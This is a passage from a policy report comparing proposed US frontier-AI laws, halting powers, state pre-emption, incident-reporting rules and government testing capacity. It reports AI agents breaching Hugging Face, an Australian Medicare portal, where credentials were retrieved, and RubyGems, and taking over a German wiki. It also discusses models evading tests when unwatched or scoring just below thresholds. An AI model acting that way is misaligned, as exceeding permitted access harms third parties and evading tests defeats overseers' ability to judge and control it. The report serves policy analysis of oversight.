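| When can the government stop one? | When the Commerce Secretary finds a release unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency | Whenever it withholds approval | When the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | When a judge agrees that there is an imminent risk |
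| What happens to state laws? | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | It overrides those on disclosure, audits and incidents |

MONITOR has the simplest rule, which is that a developer would need permission for every covered release. The burden would fall on the developer, so officials wouldn't have to discover a danger in time to intervene. But any such requirement depends on somebody doing the checking. Commenting on one blueprint for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the blueprint's approval requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could keep up with new models.

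Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three bills. Under it, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it, even internally, and the model would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' outline of 19 November was less specific. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority". Under the draft, that authority would take effect almost immediately, while most other duties would take effect after the 18 months discussed earlier.

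FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company joins the "large" tier if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. That would cover a well-funded company with few customers whose revenue falls below SB 53's $500 million threshold. Only the "very large" tier, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would have to undergo continuing assessment by an independent organisation.

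The assessors would ask whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to answer because they would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The developer of a very useful model could also argue that its benefits justify a larger risk.

### What it would take to halt a model

The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft both borrow figures that SB 53 uses to define which risks a company has to write about. The two federal texts use them to define when the government may intervene. It could act if a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A threshold that is harmless in a disclosure law could leave officials unable to act when it limits their power to intervene.

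Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. The power might still have applied, because both texts cover foreseeable harm and officials need not wait until it happens. But they would have to show that harm on this scale was close. A model that merely broke into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July, might not qualify, nor might one that was slowly becoming harder to supervise.

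The two proposals differ most in who decides. If an assessor concluded, for example, that a model was about to enable a devastating cyberattack, both would require the assessor to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could then issue a provisional order, without notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

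Under Anthropic's draft bill, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a report by Politico. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Judges can issue emergency orders within days or even hours, so the delay might be short. It would be harder for officials to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, using tests that the developer's own experts could dispute. But the court would protect companies against an administration that wanted to shut down a model for political reasons. FRONTIER offers that protection too, but only after the order has taken effect.

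Both texts would also rule out other ways to intervene. The July version of FRONTIER makes its emergency orders the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the definition proved too narrow, officials couldn't use another power for the same purpose.

### The fight over state laws

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, making the federal rules a ceiling, or it can set a floor, which lets states demand more but not less. The choice matters a good deal for AI because the states already have laws in force, while the federal proposals are still bills.

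In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

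DeSantis has the stronger legal argument, since the president cannot repeal a state law by decree. But pressure can still lead states to weaken or drop AI legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

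In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the ban would have reached a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content. States could have kept their rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption of state law.

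Industry's case for a single rulebook is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's own assumptions. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes the more concrete point that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

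That conflict is real, but it comes from rules on consumer services. The frontier laws of California and New York have similar thresholds and require similar documents, so a developer can largely meet both with the same work. The burden of conflicting rules is therefore a stronger argument for pre-emption in other areas than in frontier safety. Fiefia, on the same panel as Schruers, objected to the length of the proposed ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

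Pre-emption has since lost support. FRONTIER, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, barred new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan changed that bar to a floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. SAFE and MONITOR also leave stronger state laws in place. Of the four proposals, only Anthropic's draft would still override the states on frontier safety.

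### Could any of these bills become law?

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Those numbers are enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need the votes of at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

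Trump has given little indication that he would sign a strong bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a December floor vote on a combined AI bill, but in early December AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

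A bargain looks more likely than an override. Republicans and technology companies want a national standard, while Democrats want audits and enforceable duties. Anthropic's draft would trade pre-emption of state laws for outside evaluation of the companies. Democrats now have less reason to accept that trade, since they hold Congress and the strongest bills leave state laws alone. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Voters are also adding to the pressure for a deal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

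States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. Laws modelled on SB 53 would widen disclosure but wouldn't give any state the power to stop a model.

### The powers missing almost everywhere

Hardly any regime could order a developer to halt a training run because the model was becoming dangerous. The EU's powers are tied to the market and China's to public services, while California and New York rely on disclosure. A government might try to use an emergency law written for another purpose, but the developer could challenge that in court. In the United States, the July version of FRONTIER would close this gap by allowing the Commerce Secretary to suspend development as well as release, but only once the risk was imminent. It may be impossible to establish that during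 training.

Internal deployment is slightly better covered, because developers must describe some of its risks to California. But no California authority can order a company to stop using a model internally. SAFE would have officials test a model before internal use begins, and FRONTIER's emergency orders would also cover internal use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to maintain a technical means of shutting down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Such an order might limit the damage but would come too late to prevent the initial harm.

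No regime in the table limits how fast AI capabilities may grow. Such limits appear only in proposals, the most detailed of which is in SAFE. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds on the inputs to development. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have the same centre only monitor how far AI systems can develop their successors.

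A legal limit on capability growth would need a measure that a company couldn't easily dispute. Estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up, described in the previous section, range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, so a developer accused of exceeding a limit could choose the analysis that cleared it. Officials could measure inputs such as computing power more reliably, but a company that found a more efficient training method could stay within an input limit and still advance faster than the law intended.

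## How soon would governments learn that something had gone wrong?

Officials can use their legal powers only once they know about a problem. Several times in 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without permission while their developers were training or testing them. Those incidents are a practical test of how quickly governments learn that something has gone wrong.

### Who noticed first

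A dash in the table means that none of the accounts cited below gives a date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority heard | When the public heard | Who made it public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A dormant German wiki | Spring | – | – | Early September | Reuters |
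| RubyGems, a library of shared software | May | – | OpenAI did not tell the EU | By mid-September | Outsiders |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | – | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| US government websites | Summer | – | – | By 25 September | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery of it to 20 July. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to LawAI's *The EU AI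 Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, yet Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to spot an intruder, which a clinic or a town council might not have.

Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. An experimental OpenAI model was researching spending on medicines when it got into non-public files on a government portal that publishes health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours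 after it was sent. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it five days later.

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the figure most people quote, but that figure runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for 54 of those days. It investigated only because of the attack on Hugging Face, so Australia might never have learned of the breach if Hugging Face hadn't detected that attack.

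The first notice, OpenAI's email, was also wrong about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for ministers on 18 September repeated this and called the incident "low impact". Ten days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the extracts from the apology in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had retrieved credentials. The apology also listed three other Australian agencies whose sites the company's agents had used. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had described those contacts as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but OpenAI wrote that it was unclear whether some material from a Victorian health agency should have been accessible.

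The harm was small. The portal held no personal medical details, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. But news of a much worse breach might have arrived the same way, through a review that began after a different attack and an inbox that staff checked once a day.

Companies didn't volunteer some of the other incidents. OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after outsiders had reported it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Its officials also knew that agents had taken over the German wiki but decided not to disclose the episode, which OpenAI later said wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The Associated Press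 reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a written disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six incident reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident need not cause harm to qualify, so the policy is broader than most of the laws. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and when to publish it. One of the six cases dated from October 2025. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had written to Services Australia six days before publishing the reports. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to a slower track for cases that affect third parties, though OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice of such cases as soon as possible. No industry-wide standard exists, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI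 discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers, then asking who would detect it. Judging by the record of 2026, the developer or the company renting out the computers would be most likely to do so. Governments would probably depend on one of them to tell them.

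### What would the law have caught?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical words. The table compares the first two with the European rules.

| Rule | What triggers a report? | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that kills or injures; a catastrophe; deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not reportable, according to a state official | Very unlikely |
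| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful on the wording alone | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Probably; OpenAI reported it | Uncertain |

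Three of SB 53's four triggers apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack arguably met the first two of those conditions but doubt that it met the last, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, state emergency official Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

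SB 53 was meant to give lawmakers evidence about AI risks so they could write better rules later, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. By that standard, a reporting trigger that leaves out the Hugging Face attack is too narrow. The report is meant to prompt an investigation, but a developer often can't know whether an incident shows greater catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it.

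California would learn little even from a report that met the threshold. The developer only has to state when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in internal use, and give a "short and plain" account. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the law doesn't let the state emergency office demand a follow-up. The correction about credentials in the Medicare case came in a voluntary public statement, and a developer reporting to California could have left the first version uncorrected.

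The EU's AI Act has a different flaw, because lawmakers wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition includes "serious harm to property", which appears to mean physical damage and would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding law. OpenAI, which signed the Code, reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office.

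It's less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act mostly covers models on the EU market. LawAI argues that the Act applied because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. Once the Act applied, a report that omitted the internal model would have been useless. That argument wouldn't cover the Medicare breach if, as OpenAI's account suggests, only an experimental internal model was involved. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about that breach. It didn't report the RubyGems incident, in which its agents uploaded hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

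Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems, so Article 73 probably binds no one in practice yet. It also covers only products on the EU market, which would exclude an experimental model in a laboratory.

Every fixed deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the incident. If the Code's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before its email. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, it would have been due 14 days before the email. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the breach, and the report would have gone to authorities in the EU or California rather than Australia. The AI Act lets EU regulators share information with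 countries that sign confidentiality agreements, so they could have warned Australia if such an agreement existed.

### Proposals for better incident reports

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI proposes replacing judgments about risk with events that anyone can recognise. A developer would have to report if a model circumvented its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, or if someone stole unreleased weights, whether or not harm followed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to establish whether the main model in the attack exceeded that threshold.

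LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This is the only part of the proposal that applies before a developer knows about an incident, and it's probably the hardest to enforce. OpenAI's retrospective search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a regulator would have to decide how much searching is reasonable at that scale.

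In Washington, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would require companies to report incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use. Like SB 53, it would not require reports of deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it. The Trump administration prefers a system without new legislation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the president's AI task force warned companies in October that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches. The task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

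### Progress that leaves no victim

A company may notice that it has been hacked, but nobody outside an AI developer would notice if the developer's models were doing most of its research. If automated AI research speeds up progress sharply, the first signs will be in the developer's internal records, such as computing logs and staff assignments.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on AI's role in research, but the two companies measure different things. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reports how often its agents complete research tasks of a given length. A model could lead a quarter of the work because that quarter is easy, and an agent with a high success rate might receive only a few tasks. Nobody can convert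 one measure into the other or use them to tell which company is further along.

Both companies also assess themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. These figures may still be useful for tracking one company over time, provided it keeps the definition fixed. METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier, is the main outside check, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

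Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose that companies publish much more, including figures on models' general abilities, what drives improvement in them, and how well models do research tasks. Companies would also report how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks, and what rules of behaviour they train their models to follow. The most revealing figures would be the gap in ability between internal and released models, the share of computing power used for experiments that AI designed, and how often a person reviews the work.

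Almost none of this reporting is compulsory. In January 2024, the US government used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War, to collect information on frontier AI development. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it. LawAI notes that SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use create a perverse incentive, because a company that assesses its internal models less thoroughly has less to report.

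Fist and colleagues want Congress to require reports on incidents and risk management, but would leave disclosure of figures on research automation voluntary. LawAI would require quarterly reports on the risks of automated AI research, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level. A federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI development.

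If disclosure is voluntary, a company would have most reason to stop publishing its figures just when its research was accelerating, because they would then be most useful to competitors and most alarming to regulators. Requiring confidential reports to a government instead would make the figures less likely to reach competitors. The argument for keeping disclosure voluntary is that nobody yet knows which figures matter, so a law might fix the wrong measure in place, though officials could revise the required measures if the law let them.

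### Insiders and demands for information

Employees can report what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects those who reasonably believe that their employer's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that the protection covers only a vaguely defined group of employees responsible for critical safety incidents, and that the danger must meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer who learned that agents had taken over a German wiki could hardly have claimed that the danger met that threshold.

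The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would also cover security vulnerabilities and lesser dangers to public safety. It hasn't passed. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a worrying experiment on an internal model may not breach the AI Act.

The European Commission's power to demand documents, which also dates from August 2026, could compensate for incident reports that lack detail. Officials who received a two-paragraph notice could require the technical records behind it. The power is less useful for finding unreported problems, because officials have to know what to ask for.

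### Objections to wider reporting

Companies worry about trade secrets. Fist and colleagues answer that leading developers in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical figures, and that the public interest in a company's progress towards automated research outweighs its commercial concerns. They make an exception for new breakthroughs. Their answer is persuasive for reports that only officials read but weaker for published ones, because a precise breakdown of what speeds up research could help a competitor even if the general trend were common knowledge.

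Publishing details of an incident too early can also help attackers. While Services Australia was still examining its portal, its security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could first send a bare notice, then a full report after dealing with the incident. Australia could then have learned of the breach in August without anyone being told how to repeat it. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Under SB 53, California can't pass an incident report to other developers with the same weakness, and the public receives only annual totals.

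If governments received more reports, they might miss the important ones. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that the agency's inbox attracted hoaxes, which is one reason a real warning could sit there unread. If developers had to report every near miss, a small office might receive thousands of reports. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine minor events in periodic, anonymised reports and reserving rapid notice for the most severe. This would probably keep the volume manageable, but the government would still need people who could recognise a serious case among routine ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment's study, California has yet to decide how to sort incident reports.

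A duty to report can also put the companies that look hardest for incidents at a disadvantage. A developer that searches billions of records will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will seem less safe. Aviation deals with this by protecting people from sanctions when they report incidents. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could promise more lenient treatment to companies that report everything. Full protection would be risky if it also covered a company whose carelessness caused the incident.

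Some opponents of SB 53 were more concerned about what would follow it. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that AI companies in 2025 saw the reporting duty as the start of a slippery slope. OpenAI warned of a "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the state environmental law that critics blame for California's housing shortage. The company has since called for common global standards for incident reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

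If the number of reports fell, even officials who received all of them would have to work out why. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* points out that models might stop trying to escape their test environments because developers had aligned them better, or might learn to try only when nobody was watching, and either change would reduce the number of reports.

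## Do governments have the staff, money and tests to judge a frontier model?

Someone in government has to work out what a worrying test result or incident report means. Britain pays for a large team of testers but gives them no power over developers. The European Commission has that power, but only some of its AI staff work on safety. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, gives its testing centre about an eighth of the British team's budget.

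### Who does the testing

The table compares the main public bodies. A dash means that none of the accounts cited below gives a figure or description.

| Body | Money and staff | Access before release | Power over developers | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year; a small staff | If developers agree | None | No model reports since the summer of 2026 |
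| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | If developers agree | None | Research based on its tests |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties | A written report by the date of sale, from companies that signed the Code | The Commission can demand documents, test a model and restrict it | Guidance on the rules |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | – | Officials test public services before they open | Can keep a service from opening | – |
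| Chinese research institutes | – | – | None of their own | Safety tests and risk frameworks |

The American budget figure comes from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which puts it at about one-eighth of Britain's. The $80 million figure for Britain is calculated from that ratio. The AI Office's staff total included lawyers, economists and people who promote AI use, and only one of the office's units was responsible for AI safety.

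Britain's spending has produced public research. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, cite a December 2025 report in which the institute brought together its research on more than 30 frontier systems. But a developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop giving it models.

In China, separate bodies regulate AI services and study frontier risks. The Cyberspace Administration vets services, mostly for forbidden content. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has published a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. It's unclear how much of this research reaches the officials who approve services.

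Governments can also share the work of testing. Several have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run joint tests of agents and published its members' points of agreement on automated evaluations. This should help small countries most, since they can reuse tests instead of inventing their own. They would still need access to the model and someone to interpret the results.

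### The American centre

CAISSI, now short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had three heads in 2026. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as its acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that other staff had also left and that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

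The centre's $10 million annual budget would be small even if the centre were running smoothly. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the budget pays for 33 people and no computing time. That is five or six people for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the government fine a developer $10 million, as much as the centre's annual budget, for one day's violation of an emergency order.

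Several bills in Congress would nevertheless give the centre, or the department that runs it, much more to do. The SAFE draft would require government evaluators to test models before their developers used them internally. Without a much larger budget, officials would have to either approve models after a superficial look or hold up safe models because nobody had time to examine them. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

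Two former officials also told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the request. The evidence is therefore thin, and it doesn't establish that anyone has altered a finding.

Critics of the arrangement fear that politics could influence judgments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security issue, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

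Others think that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a centre with no legal powers depends on companies wanting to cooperate, and a company may take a call from the White House more seriously than one from a small office in the Commerce Department. Officials who learned of a dangerous model could also more quickly reach someone with the power to act. If the arrangement works this way, the centre should get a larger budget and a permanent director, but it had neither by early November.

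Political pressure could also work against a developer. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the company shipped Mythos Preview. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. A company in such a dispute has reason to worry about who sees its test results and how they might use them.

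Publishing results regularly would reduce both dangers, because outsiders could compare the centre's findings with their own tests of the same model. The Associated Press contrasts AI with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. When a testing body publishes nothing, people outside government can't tell whether it tested carefully, suppressed its findings or did no testing.

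### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary 30-day review under the June executive order is a separate process, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the largest role. The Commerce Department's standards institute helps build the classified benchmark of hacking ability, but the NSA sets the score above which a model qualifies for review. The model goes first to the government and then to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies help choose these partners.

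Officials finished the framework for this process by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August, hours before a White House briefing, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't yet seen the details. People expected the framework to resemble the model evaluations already under way. Semafor pointed out that companies not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

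The framework was still confidential in the second week of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to the White House asking for its release. There seems to have been no report of its publication by early December.

The results are also secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish them or disclose which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't check whether officials found anything or asked for changes. The order also places the testing under nondisclosure and intellectual property protections, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

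Governments have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train models to pass a published hacking test, or to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government worries about most. But officials could still publish the rules of the process without revealing the questions: who tests a model, how long the testers have, how a company can dispute a result and what happens after a bad one.

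The framework is also narrow, because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that was good at evading human control, would not qualify unless it was also exceptionally good at hacking. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, described an even narrower scope in June, writing that the order was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for incremental versions of existing ones. If each new version is compared only with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a review. Comparing every version with the last model that officials tested would avoid this.

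The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work mainly for the government. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. They don't depend on AI developers for money, so they'd have no stake in whether a model crossed the threshold. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

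This looks like the quickest way to add qualified testers in Washington, since the government wouldn't have to build a new organisation. The federation concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and resources but considers this manageable. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, and a laboratory that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its threshold is wrong.

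A hacking benchmark also doesn't show how agents behave in ordinary use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test this, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Earlier methods checked whether the agent had booked the right flight at the end. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. CAISI launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026, but has since lost two directors.

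### How 24 countries compare

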